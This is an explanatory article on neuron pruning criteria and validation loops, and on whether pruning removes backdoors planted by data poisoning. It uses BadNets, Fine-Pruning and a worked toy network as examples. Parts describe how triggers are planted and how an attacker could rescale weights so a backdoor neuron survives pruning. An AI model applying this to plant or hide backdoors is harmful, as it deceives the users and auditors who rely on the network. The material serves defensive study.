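# Neuron pruning: finding the smallest network for a task, and whether it removes backdoors

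## Neurons, spare capacity and backdoors

Neuron pruning means removing units from a trained neural network and checking whether the network still does its task. Engineers mostly prune to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. Researchers also prune to find out how much of a network a task needs, and to try to remove possible backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular pattern. Pruning against backdoors relies on the theory that the planted behaviour uses neurons that the task doesn't.

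### Neurons, channels and attention heads

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

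The fixed function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. Some networks use smoother functions, such as GELU, which the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* mentions. GELU turns a total of −1 into about −0.16, so neurons that use it rarely output exactly zero. Covering both kinds of network requires a looser definition, in which a neuron is dormant when its average activation on ordinary inputs is zero or very low.

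Image networks use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces one grid of activations, called a channel, which records where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the two papers that introduced backdoor attacks, treats each position in a channel as a neuron, so all neurons in a channel share one filter. In work on pruning, "pruning a neuron" in a convolutional network instead means removing one output channel, because the shared weights can't be removed for one position and kept for the others.

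Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons with attention layers. Attention layers move information between the words of a text. Each has several heads that work in parallel. A head's query and key matrices determine how strongly each word draws on every other word, and its value matrix determines what information passes along. An output matrix combines the results of all the heads.

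### Removing a neuron and removing a weight

Removing a neuron cuts every connection into and out of it, whereas removing a weight cuts only one. The handwritten-digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used has a hidden layer of 512 neurons, each of which receives 512 numbers and feeds ten output neurons. Deleting one of these neurons removes 512 incoming weights, one bias and ten outgoing weights, 523 numbers in all. A neuron in the same network's first convolutional layer is a filter of only 25 weights, but deleting it also removes 800 weights from the next layer, because each of the 32 filters there has 25 weights that apply to the deleted filter's output.

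Removing an attention head means deleting several columns from the query, key and value matrices and several rows from the output matrix, according to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026). This works cleanly only in standard attention. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, and according to the paper, no known head-pruning method applies to it. Researchers often set weights to zero instead of deleting them, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) did with attention heads. Switching off a component to see what changes is more broadly called ablation, and some ablations replace the component's output with its average instead of zero.

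Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or heads, while unstructured pruning removes scattered weights. Structured pruning leaves smaller but ordinary matrices, which run faster on standard hardware. Scattered zeros often bring no speed-up without special hardware or software. But as *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) points out, removing a very large share of a network is harder when whole rows and columns must be removed together.

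Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) proved in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* that the gap between weight pruning and neuron pruning can be exponential. They asked how many hidden neurons an untrained network with random weights and one hidden layer needs before pruning alone can make it approximate a single given ReLU neuron to within an error ε. A number that grows with log(1/ε) is enough if individual weights can be removed, but the number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε if only whole neurons can be. Tightening the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore at most doubles the requirement for weight pruning, while it multiplies the minimum for neuron pruning by a hundred. Weight pruning needs fewer neurons because it can select, from many random weights, a subset whose sum is close to the target value, whereas neuron pruning has to keep or drop each neuron with all its weights.

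The theorem covers untrained networks whose surviving weights stay fixed, so it doesn't estimate how much neuron pruning harms a trained network. It is still relevant to finding the smallest network for a task, because the answer can depend heavily on what may be removed.

### Training, validation and test data

Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to bring its outputs closer to the correct labels on a set of examples called the training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the validation data, to make choices such as when to stop training. They also usually use accuracy on the validation data to decide how many neurons to prune. They use the test data only for the final measurement, because a set that has already guided choices tends to give too high a score.

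Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, with small adjustments and usually much less data. It is faster than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, a well-known network of the 2010s, in under an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days.

### Backdoors and the defender's position

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern, word or feature that sets it off. In the best-known example from Gu and colleagues, a road-sign classifier recognises ordinary stop signs correctly but labels them as speed-limit signs when they have a certain sticker on them. They planted this behaviour by data poisoning, which meant adding copies of training images with the trigger pasted in and a false label attached, then training the network on the mixture. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network labelled about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit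 signs. It made the same mistake when they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it.

A backdoored classifier's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Papers calculate this rate differently. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) leaves out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, since a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack. For attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a target class, Liu and colleagues used one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones.

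Gu and colleagues described two ways a user can end up with a backdoored network. The user may pay an outside company to train a network, or may download a trained one and adapt it. For the outsourcing case, Liu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who can alter the training data and procedure at will and even set weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture the user ordered or see the user's validation data.

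The defender therefore has the finished network, including its weights, but took no part in training it and does not know the trigger, or even whether there is one. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% of the defences start from this position, after training. They say this is commonly considered the worst case for a defender, because the attack has already succeeded.

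The defender does have a small set of clean examples, which Abad and colleagues call a standard assumption in the field. The set can be very small. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives ten clean samples per class as an example. Many defences require clean examples from the original training data, but Abad and colleagues consider that unrealistic for networks that people download from public repositories such as Hugging Face. They think it more reasonable to assume that the defender has new examples of the same kind.

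A good score on these clean examples is no evidence that the network is safe, because two networks that behave the same on clean inputs get the same score, however differently they respond to the trigger. In one of the digit experiments in *BadNets*, a small bright mark in the corner of the image made the backdoored network read each digit as the next one up. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. A user who compared the two on validation data would have preferred the backdoored one, although it mislabelled more than 99% of the marked digits as the attacker intended.

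### Two claims about pruning

The first claim is that if one removes neurons for as long as accuracy holds, what remains is the part of the network the task needs. The claim starts from the idea that networks have spare capacity. A network's capacity is the range of behaviour that its neurons and weights can encode, and its spare capacity is whatever the task leaves unused. Ferré and colleagues write that modern networks often contain orders of magnitude more parameters than seem necessary, and that heavy pruning after training can still leave comparable performance. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) cites 2019 work in which researchers removed many attention heads from transformers with limited effect on the task.

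The second claim is that removing the rest also removes hidden behaviour. Liu and colleagues based their argument on the success of backdoor attacks. A backdoored network does its official task about as well as a clean one of the same size while also carrying out the attack, so the official task cannot have needed all of the network's capacity. Gu and colleagues had earlier described how a backdoor might use the existing neurons. Ideally, an attacker would attach a separate small network that recognises the trigger and overrides the normal answer, but the user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker must fit the recogniser in among the existing neurons. In their road-sign classifier, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. If a backdoor always works through such neurons, a defender can delete it without knowing the trigger.

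A network can have room for a second behaviour, such as a backdoor, even if that behaviour has no neurons of its own. The behaviour could run through neurons that the task also uses, as a different combination or strength of activations. A defender who deletes only idle neurons will then miss it. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

### A toy network

A network with four hidden neurons is small enough to check all this by hand. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and t, each of which is either 0 or 1. The task is to answer 1 only when x1 = x2 = 1. The input t is the trigger, and clean inputs have t = 0. The hidden neurons are:

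- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), a copy of h1
- h3 = ReLU(t)
- h4, whose bias is so low that it never fires

The network computes the weighted sum 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 1·h3 + 0.1·h4 and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 0.4. With three binary inputs, there are only eight cases.

| x1 | x2 | t | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Weighted sum | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
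| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The network is right on all four clean inputs, so its clean accuracy is 100%. When t = 1, h3 alone adds 1 to the sum, which exceeds the threshold of 0.4. The answer is then 1 whatever x1 and x2 are, so the attack success rate is also 100%.

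The counting rule doesn't affect that figure, but it would affect the figure for a network with no backdoor. A network that ignored t would still output 1 when x1 = x2 = 1 and t = 1, because 1 is the correct answer there. Its attack success rate would be 25% over all four triggered inputs, but 0% over the three that remain after dropping the input already in the target class.

The toy network's defender has the four clean inputs and does not know that t matters. On those inputs, h1 and h2 always agree, so one of them is redundant. Both h3 and h4 stay at zero, so the defender cannot tell from their activations which one carries the backdoor and which one does nothing.

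## How pruning criteria rank neurons

A pruning criterion gives every neuron a score, and pruning usually removes the neurons with the lowest scores first. In the toy network, scoring neurons by the size of their output weights separates the backdoor neuron h3 from the idle neuron h4, which activations on clean inputs could not do. But this criterion gives h3 the highest score, so pruning removes it last. The choice of criterion therefore affects both how small a network becomes and whether a backdoor neuron survives.

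Some criteria rank neurons only by their weights, and some by their activations. Others estimate how removing a neuron would affect the loss, the measure of output error that training minimises. The criteria differ greatly in how much data and computation they need.

### Weight size

The cheapest criterion is weight size, or magnitude. For a single weight w the score is |w|, and for a neuron it is usually the sum over all its weights:

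score = |w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|

The L1 norm criterion ranks each filter by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) gives the usual rationale that filters with small weights generally produce small activations and so have little effect on the output. The criterion needs no data and takes one pass over the weights. *Effective Model Pruning* cites a 2019 study that found the criterion competitive across architectures, given careful scheduling.

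Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights first, makes sense only if a neuron's inputs are of similar size, as *Wanda++* (2025) points out. In language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 contributes 5 to the total, while a weight of 1 on an input of 0.5 contributes 0.5. Magnitude pruning still removes the weight of 0.1 first.

Magnitude pruning can severely damage a model. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed two of every four neighbouring weights from Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity from about 5 to 5,975, whereas Wanda, a criterion that also uses the size of the inputs, raised it to 16.

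Ranking whole neurons by weight size can also fail. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compared four weight-only criteria on Llama-3.2 models, whose gated layers use two sets of incoming weights for each neuron. Removing only 10% of the neurons raised perplexity on one language test by thousands of percent under three of the criteria, and by 230% under the fourth, which uses the extremes of a neuron's weights.

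Magnitude scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose someone multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. The network computes the same function, but a score based on incoming weights rises tenfold and one based on outgoing weights falls to a tenth. An attacker who can set weights by hand could use this to move a backdoor neuron up or down the ranking.

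### Activity on sample inputs

Activity criteria rank neurons by their outputs on example inputs. They need no labels and only one forward pass per example. The simplest is average activation, the mean of a neuron's outputs over all examples and, for a channel, over all positions in the image. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov et al., 2016) describes this criterion and a variant that uses the standard deviation.

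Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, counted zeros instead. For a channel with M positions and a set of N examples, their score is

share of zeros = (number of outputs equal to zero) / (N × M)

and neurons with a high share go first. They applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, using 50,000 validation images. They found 631 neurons that output zero more than 90% of the time. The average share ranged from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last.

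They removed neurons that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, which is about 16% of a layer if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. After each round they retrained the network and measured the shares again. Six rounds on two layers cut the last convolutional layer from 512 channels to 390 and the first fully connected layer from 4,096 neurons to 1,513. The whole network shrank by a factor of 2.59. The correct class was among the network's top five answers for 89.8% of images, up from 88.4% before pruning.

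That improvement may not be due to pruning, because the original network didn't get the extra training. Zhang (2026) controlled for this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* by also fine-tuning an unpruned copy of the network.

The share of zeros is of little use for networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. Both activity scores can also undervalue a neuron that responds to one rare class, because it is inactive on almost every image even though the network may need it for that class.

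Average activation can also rank a neuron too high. A neuron that always outputs 5 scores high, but deleting it and adding its constant contribution to the next layer's biases would not change any answer. FLAP, a pruning method for language models, avoids this by scoring variation. *TriSP* (Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh, 2026) describes FLAP's score as the variance of a channel's activation times the squared size of its outgoing weights. FLAP then adds the average contribution of the removed channels back as a bias.

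### Loss after ablation

A more direct test is to switch a neuron off and see how much the loss rises:

score(i) = loss without neuron i − loss of the full network

Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* (1989), one of the earliest papers on pruning, defines a unit's relevance as the network's error on a set of examples without the unit, minus its error with the unit. Li and colleagues use the same difference to score filters in image networks. A negative score means the network does better on those examples without the neuron.

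The method needs labelled examples. For language models, ordinary text is enough because the next word serves as the label. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each neuron needs its own pass over the data. Scoring the 4,096 neurons of one VGG-16 layer on 50,000 images would take about 205 million image evaluations. *CNNPruner* (2020), a tool for pruning image networks, approximates the loss change to avoid this computation.

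Even exact scores measure only the effect of removing one neuron at a time. Li and colleagues note that the effect of removing several filters together is nonlinear and hard to calculate from the individual scores. If two neurons do the same job, each can look dispensable because the other is still there.

### Activation times gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation a is the rate at which the loss changes when a changes slightly. Setting a to zero changes it by −a. If the loss followed a straight line, it would change by −a times the gradient. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) derives the resulting score:

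score = |a × ∂L/∂a|

Molchanov and colleagues used this estimate, a first-order Taylor expansion, to prune convolutional filters. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients during training, covers every neuron in one backward pass, so the number of passes no longer grows with the number of neurons tested.

The same estimate works for weights, with w in place of a. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) calculated |w × ∂L/∂w| for each weight of a language model and added up the values within each attention head or neuron. They followed LLM-Pruner, a widely used method, and needed only 32 examples from each dataset.

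*MWOP* (2026) adds up the products over all the words and image patches of an example before taking the absolute value, so a neuron that helps in one place and hurts in another can get a low score because the two effects cancel. Taking absolute values first would count both effects.

The straight-line estimate is unreliable when removing a neuron changes the network substantially. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so every score is zero even if removing a neuron would greatly increase the loss. Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory. Kara laouar and colleagues write that a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 GB in half precision, and LLM-Pruner must also store a gradient for every weight. They compare a gradient-free method that ran on a single 48 GB graphics card with gradient-based methods that needed 80 to 640 GB.

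### Curvature

LeCun and colleagues took the bend in the loss into account in Optimal Brain Damage, which they presented in 1989. When a weight changes by δ, the second-order estimate of the change in loss is

change ≈ g × δ + ½ × h × δ²

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum, so g is about zero. Deleting the weight means δ = −w, which gives

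score = ½ × h × w²

Removing a small weight can raise the loss more than removing a large one if the loss curves steeply in the small weight's direction and is flat in the large weight's direction.

Optimal Brain Damage treats weights as independent. Hassibi and Stork dropped that assumption a few years later in Optimal Brain Surgeon, which uses the full table H of curvatures for every pair of weights, the Hessian. Its score for weight q is

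score = wq² / (2 × [H⁻¹]qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the table and the subscript picks out the entry for q. The division by that entry allows for adjustment of the other weights. The score is the loss that remains after they have compensated for the deletion as well as they can, and the method also calculates the adjustment.

The table has one entry for each pair of weights, so for 7 billion weights it would have about 49 quintillion entries. Salim and colleagues call this infeasible for large language models. They replaced the curvature with the average squared gradient, known as the empirical Fisher information, and left out the weight's size.

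SparseGPT makes the curvature calculation practical by working on one weight matrix at a time, and SlimGPT extends the approach to whole heads and neurons. *StructPrune* (2025) still describes gradient and curvature methods as often computationally intensive or numerically unstable at scale.

### Learned scale factors and masks

Instead of calculating a score, one can attach an adjustable multiplier to each neuron and let an optimiser decide which neurons to turn down. Network slimming, a method for image networks, uses multipliers that are already there. Many such networks apply batch normalisation, which brings each channel's activations to a standard range and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. Network slimming adds a penalty to the training loss:

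total = loss + λ × (sum of |γ| over all channels)

The penalty pushes each channel's factor towards zero, and pruning removes the channels with the smallest factors. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, removes more channels. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes a variant that uses the first-order estimate to predict the effect of setting a factor to zero.

Learned masks leave the trained weights alone. Zhang gave each of the 74,160 units of an image transformer a number m and minimised

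total = prediction loss + λ × (sum of σ(m) over all units)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the sum is a smooth count of the units kept. Units with m above zero stayed, and the rest output their average. The aim was to find the circuit for one image class, meaning the part of the network that is enough to reproduce the model's decisions about that class.

Because the optimiser adjusts all the masks together, this method can avoid removing both neurons in a duplicate pair. However, it requires a separate optimisation. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports that this takes about six minutes on one graphics card for LLaMA-2-7B, while *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports using around 30 million tokens of text to learn its masks.

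In Zhang's transformer, the size of the circuit found depends on how the search handles LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size. Removing units shrinks the activations, and LayerNorm then amplifies the remaining ones, so a few units can compensate for many missing ones. Zhang limited this amplification to keep circuits comparable, because without the limit, circuits in heavily pruned models looked smaller than they should have.

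### Weight size times input size

Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", was a response to the failure of magnitude pruning on language models. For the weight from input j to output neuron i, the score is

score = |Wij| × ‖Xj‖

where ‖Xj‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over a small set of calibration texts. In the example of the weight of 0.1 on an input of 50, the products are in the right order. Wanda needs no labels, gradients or weight updates. It compares weights only within the same output neuron, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, so every output neuron loses the same share of its inputs.

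Removing whole neurons requires one score per neuron. Kara laouar and colleagues calculate this score by multiplying the average absolute value of the neuron's outgoing weights by the typical size of its activation. *SEAP* (2025) uses Wanda-sp, another extension of Wanda, which scores groups of weights together.

Wanda doesn't measure the effect on the loss, and it gives a large constant activation a high score even if a bias could replace it. It can also damage the model. When Wagner and colleagues used Wanda to remove two of every four weights from Qwen-2.5-14B, perplexity rose from about 2 to 243. Accuracy on a set of standard tests fell much less, from 71.1% to 63.8%.

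### Choices around the score

*Scalpel and Brush* (2026) says that a pruned language model's quality also depends on the calibration data and on how pruning is spread across layers, and that people choose both by hand in most work.

The calibration data can change which components look important. Wagner and colleagues pruned Qwen-2.5-32B and then adjusted its remaining weights on the same calibration data. With general web text, the pruned model solved 25.9% of a set of coding problems. With code, it solved 54.9%, but its average on general tests fell from 69.1% to 65.9%. The data affected both which components were removed and how the remaining weights were adjusted, so these figures don't isolate the effect on the ranking. They suggest that a component can look unimportant because processing the calibration examples doesn't require it. Someone pruning to remove a backdoor relies on this,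 since clean examples never contain the trigger.

Scores also need a common scale before neurons from different layers can be ranked together, because raw scores can be larger in some layers just because the activations there are larger. Kara laouar and colleagues subtract each layer's average score and divide by the layer's standard deviation before ranking all layers together. They also adjust for the number of weights in each component, since an attention head in LLaMA-2-7B contains about 171 times as many weights as a neuron.

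The alternative is to remove the same share from every layer. In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, the choice between the two methods made little difference at up to 30% pruning. At 50%, removing the same share from every layer gave a perplexity of 53.5, compared with 27.6 when the share could vary.

Pruning can also remove all the chosen neurons in one step or work in rounds, recalculating the scores each time. Hu and colleagues found that trimming four groups of VGG-16 layers at once cut top-five accuracy from 88.4% to 46.7%. Retraining raised it to 89.6%, but after two more rounds accuracy was 87.6%, and the network was less compressed than when they trimmed two layers.

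Salim and colleagues measured how much pruning changes a ranking. They scored the heads and neurons of Llama models, pruned some, scored the rest again and compared the two orders. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. The highest and lowest ranks were the most stable. They suggest that these changes could explain why pruning in rounds works better than pruning in one step, but they didn't test this.

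### Comparisons on language models

A useful criterion should at least beat random removal. *Efficient LLMs with AMP* (2025) tested this on LLaMA-2 7B by removing structures in three orders, with the least important first, the most important first, or at random. Removing the most important first scored more than 25 percentage points lower than removing the least important first at every pruning ratio, and random removal fell in between. *MWOP* tested activation, Wanda-style and gradient scores on a model that handles images and text, and found that score-based removal generally beat random removal.

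It is less clear which of the reasonable criteria is best. Kara laouar and colleagues compared LLM-Pruner and FLAP with their own method, TriSP, which combines a Wanda-style score with a gradient score. All three methods removed whole heads and neurons from LLaMA-2-7B (which some of the paper's tables call LLaMA-7B) and used the same 512 calibration samples. The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of common-sense reasoning. The unpruned model scored 63.8%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

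| Method | Main signal | 20% pruned | 20%, repaired | 50% pruned | 50%, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | Weight × gradient | 56.4% | 58.8% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| FLAP | Activation variance × squared weights | 54.5% | 56.3% | 40.8% | 42.5% |
| TriSP | Weights, activations and gradients | 59.4% | 61.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |

"Repaired" means brief fine-tuning for LLM-Pruner and TriSP, and the added bias for FLAP. LLM-Pruner beats FLAP at 20% pruning, but at 50% without repair it performs close to chance. This reversal may be due to how the methods distribute pruning across layers rather than to their scores. FLAP and TriSP let the share of pruning vary between layers, while LLM-Pruner, at least in the version Salim and colleagues used, ranks structures within each block.

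A cleaner test on a related model, Vicuna-7B, changed only the score. At 20% pruning, the Wanda-style score, the gradient score and their combination all gave a perplexity between 8.8 and 8.9. At 40%, the range was 15.8 to 17.1. These differences are much smaller than the effect of spreading the pruning unevenly across layers.

TriSP's lead also calls for some caution, because its developers ran the comparison and left out SlimGPT, a strong competitor. They cite an average of 52.2% for SlimGPT at 50% pruning without fine-tuning, which is higher than TriSP's result after repair, though the two results may come from different sets of tests.

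Which criterion performs better can depend on the measure. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) compared LLM-Pruner and Wanda-sp on LLaMA2-7B at 20% pruning. Wanda-sp had better perplexity (17.5 against 19.2) but lower average accuracy (54.9% against 55.9%). The lower average is due to a single test of yes-or-no questions, on which Wanda-sp scored 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without that test, Wanda-sp would lead in average accuracy by about 1.4 points.

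One-step methods can fail completely at heavier pruning. In *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026), pruning 25% of Qwen2.5-14B lowered its score from 65.4% to 51.0% with Wanda-sp and 53.1% with FLAP. At 50% pruning, both methods scored about 32%, roughly the level of guessing, while the paper's iterative method scored 37.4%.

Repairing a network after pruning narrows the differences between criteria. Wagner and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-3-8B with either FLAP or Olica, both structured methods, then adjusted the remaining weights, one part of the network at a time, to reproduce the original model's activations. The adjustment lowered perplexity from 46.3 to 17.5 for FLAP and from 32.3 to 16.8 for Olica. For Qwen-2.5-7B, magnitude pruning was 18 points less accurate than Wanda before this step, but both reached 61.5% after it. Good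 accuracy after repair is therefore weak evidence that the criterion picked the right components to remove.

### The toy network under each criterion

The table gives the scores of the toy network's four hidden neurons on the four clean inputs. For the criteria that need a loss, the loss is the squared difference between the weighted sum and the correct answer, averaged over the inputs.

| Criterion | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
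|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-weight size | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average activation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of zeros (high goes first) | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy lost when removed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in loss when removed alone | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ × curvature × squared output weight | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
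| Output weight × activation norm (Wanda) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the defender prunes by average activation as long as clean accuracy holds. Removing neurons h3 and h4 first changes nothing on clean inputs. Removing h1 lowers the sum for x1 = x2 = 1 from 1 to 0.5, which still exceeds the threshold of 0.4. Removing h2 as well would make the network answer 0 to everything and cut accuracy to 75%, so the defender stops with only h2 left, and the backdoor is gone.

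If the defender ranks neurons by output-weight size, h4 is pruned first and h1 second. Pruning h2 next would again cut accuracy to 75%, so the defender stops with h2 and h3. This network also has 100% clean accuracy, but it still outputs 1 whenever t = 1, so the backdoor has survived the removal of half of the hidden neurons.

The ranking by weight size depends on which weights the defender counts. Neurons h1 and h2 each have two incoming weights of 1, while h3 has one, so a ranking by incoming weights would put h3 below them. The ranking also depends on how the weights are scaled. Changing h3 to ReLU(10t) and its output weight to 0.1 would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but move h3 from the top of the output-weight ranking to a tie with h4 at the bottom.

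The rows of zeros show how a criterion can fail to account for redundancy. Removing any single neuron does not reduce accuracy, so a defender who scored all four once and deleted every neuron with a score of zero would destroy the network. Recalculating the scores after removing h1 would raise h2's score from 0 to 25 percentage points. Activation times gradient instead gives zeros because the network fits the clean inputs perfectly, which makes the gradient of the loss zero.

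Whether a neuron counts as "unused" depends on the criterion and the set of inputs. Neuron h3 is idle by average activation on clean inputs, but it ranks as the most important neuron in the layer by output weight.

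## How validation accuracy decides which neurons are essential

A pruning criterion only ranks neurons. To find out how many a network can lose, researchers remove neurons in ranked order and measure accuracy on held-out validation data. They count a neuron as essential if removing it lowers this accuracy by more than a set tolerance.

### The prune-and-validate loop

The loop starts with a trained network and its accuracy on the validation data. It then repeats these steps:

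1. Score the neurons with a pruning criterion.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest score, or a batch of low-scoring neurons.
3. Optionally, retrain what remains.
4. Measure accuracy on the validation data.
5. If accuracy is still within the tolerance, go back to step 1. If not, put the last neurons back, then either stop or try the next ones in the order.

*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) alternates pruning with retraining. Each cycle removes a fixed share of the remaining network, then retrains it for as long as the original training took. If the share were 20%, ten cycles would leave about 11% of the network. The paper defines the prune potential as the largest share of the network that can be removed while the error stays within a set margin of the original network's error, and it uses a margin of 0.5 percentage points.

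Step 5 should compare the pruned network's accuracy with the original network's. If it compares each round only with the previous one, a loss of 0.1 points per round passes every time and adds up to 5 points after fifty rounds. Someone defending against a backdoor also has to choose the tolerance from clean accuracy alone, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

### What the verdict depends on

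In the toy network, h1 and h2 are copies of each other, h3 carries the backdoor, and h4 never fires. The table shows which neurons remain after the loop under different settings, without retraining.

| Order of removal | After a failed removal | Tolerance | Validation inputs | Neurons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h4, h1, h2, h3 | Stop | 0 | All four clean inputs | h2, h3 |
| h4, h1, h2, h3 | Restore and continue | 0 | All four clean inputs | h2 |
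| h4, h2, h1, h3 | Restore and continue | 0 | All four clean inputs | h1 |
| h4, h1, h2, h3 | Restore and continue | 25 points | All four clean inputs | None |
| h4, h1, h2, h3 | Restore and continue | 0 | All except x1 = x2 = 1 | None |

Under the ranking by output weight, the backdoor survived because pruning stopped at the first failure. A defender who restores h2 and continues pruning finds that h3 can also be removed. The choice between h1 and h2 is arbitrary, because whichever is removed first looks dispensable and the other then looks essential.

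With a tolerance of 25 points, the loop removes everything, because a network that always answers 0 is right on three of the four inputs. It also removes everything if the validation data don't include the one clean input whose correct answer is 1.

Retraining can also change which neurons count as essential. Suppose the toy network's threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.4. Removing h1 would then leave a sum of 0.5 for x1 = x2 = 1, which is too low, so h1 would count as essential. Retraining could fix this by raising h2's output weight, and h1 would no longer count as essential. On a larger scale, retraining restored the accuracy VGG-16 lost when Hu and colleagues trimmed it. Adding retraining to the loop therefore shows which neurons the others can learn to replace, rather than which ones the network relies on now.

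### Duplicates and backups

Any one neuron in the toy network can be removed without failing the accuracy test, but removing all four cuts accuracy to 75%. Trained language models contain duplicates that are less obvious. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output.

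On average, the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

Gong and colleagues also proved that some backups cannot be detected in the intact network. They constructed two components that have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one alone has no effect. Once the main component is gone, one of the two becomes important and the other stays irrelevant. Any criterion that uses only activation, gradient and the effect of removing a component alone, all measured on the intact network, gives both the same score.

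Their remedy is to measure each component's effect twice, with and without the main components, and to rank components by how much their effect grows when the main ones are removed. In the toy network, where h1 is the main component, this would distinguish h2 from h3 and h4. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. But the method requires knowing the main components in advance. Rescoring after every removal, as in step 1 of the loop, can reveal some backups without that knowledge, but only after the loop has removed the components they back up.

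This kind of compensation also occurs outside GPT-2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the predicted word had lost. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

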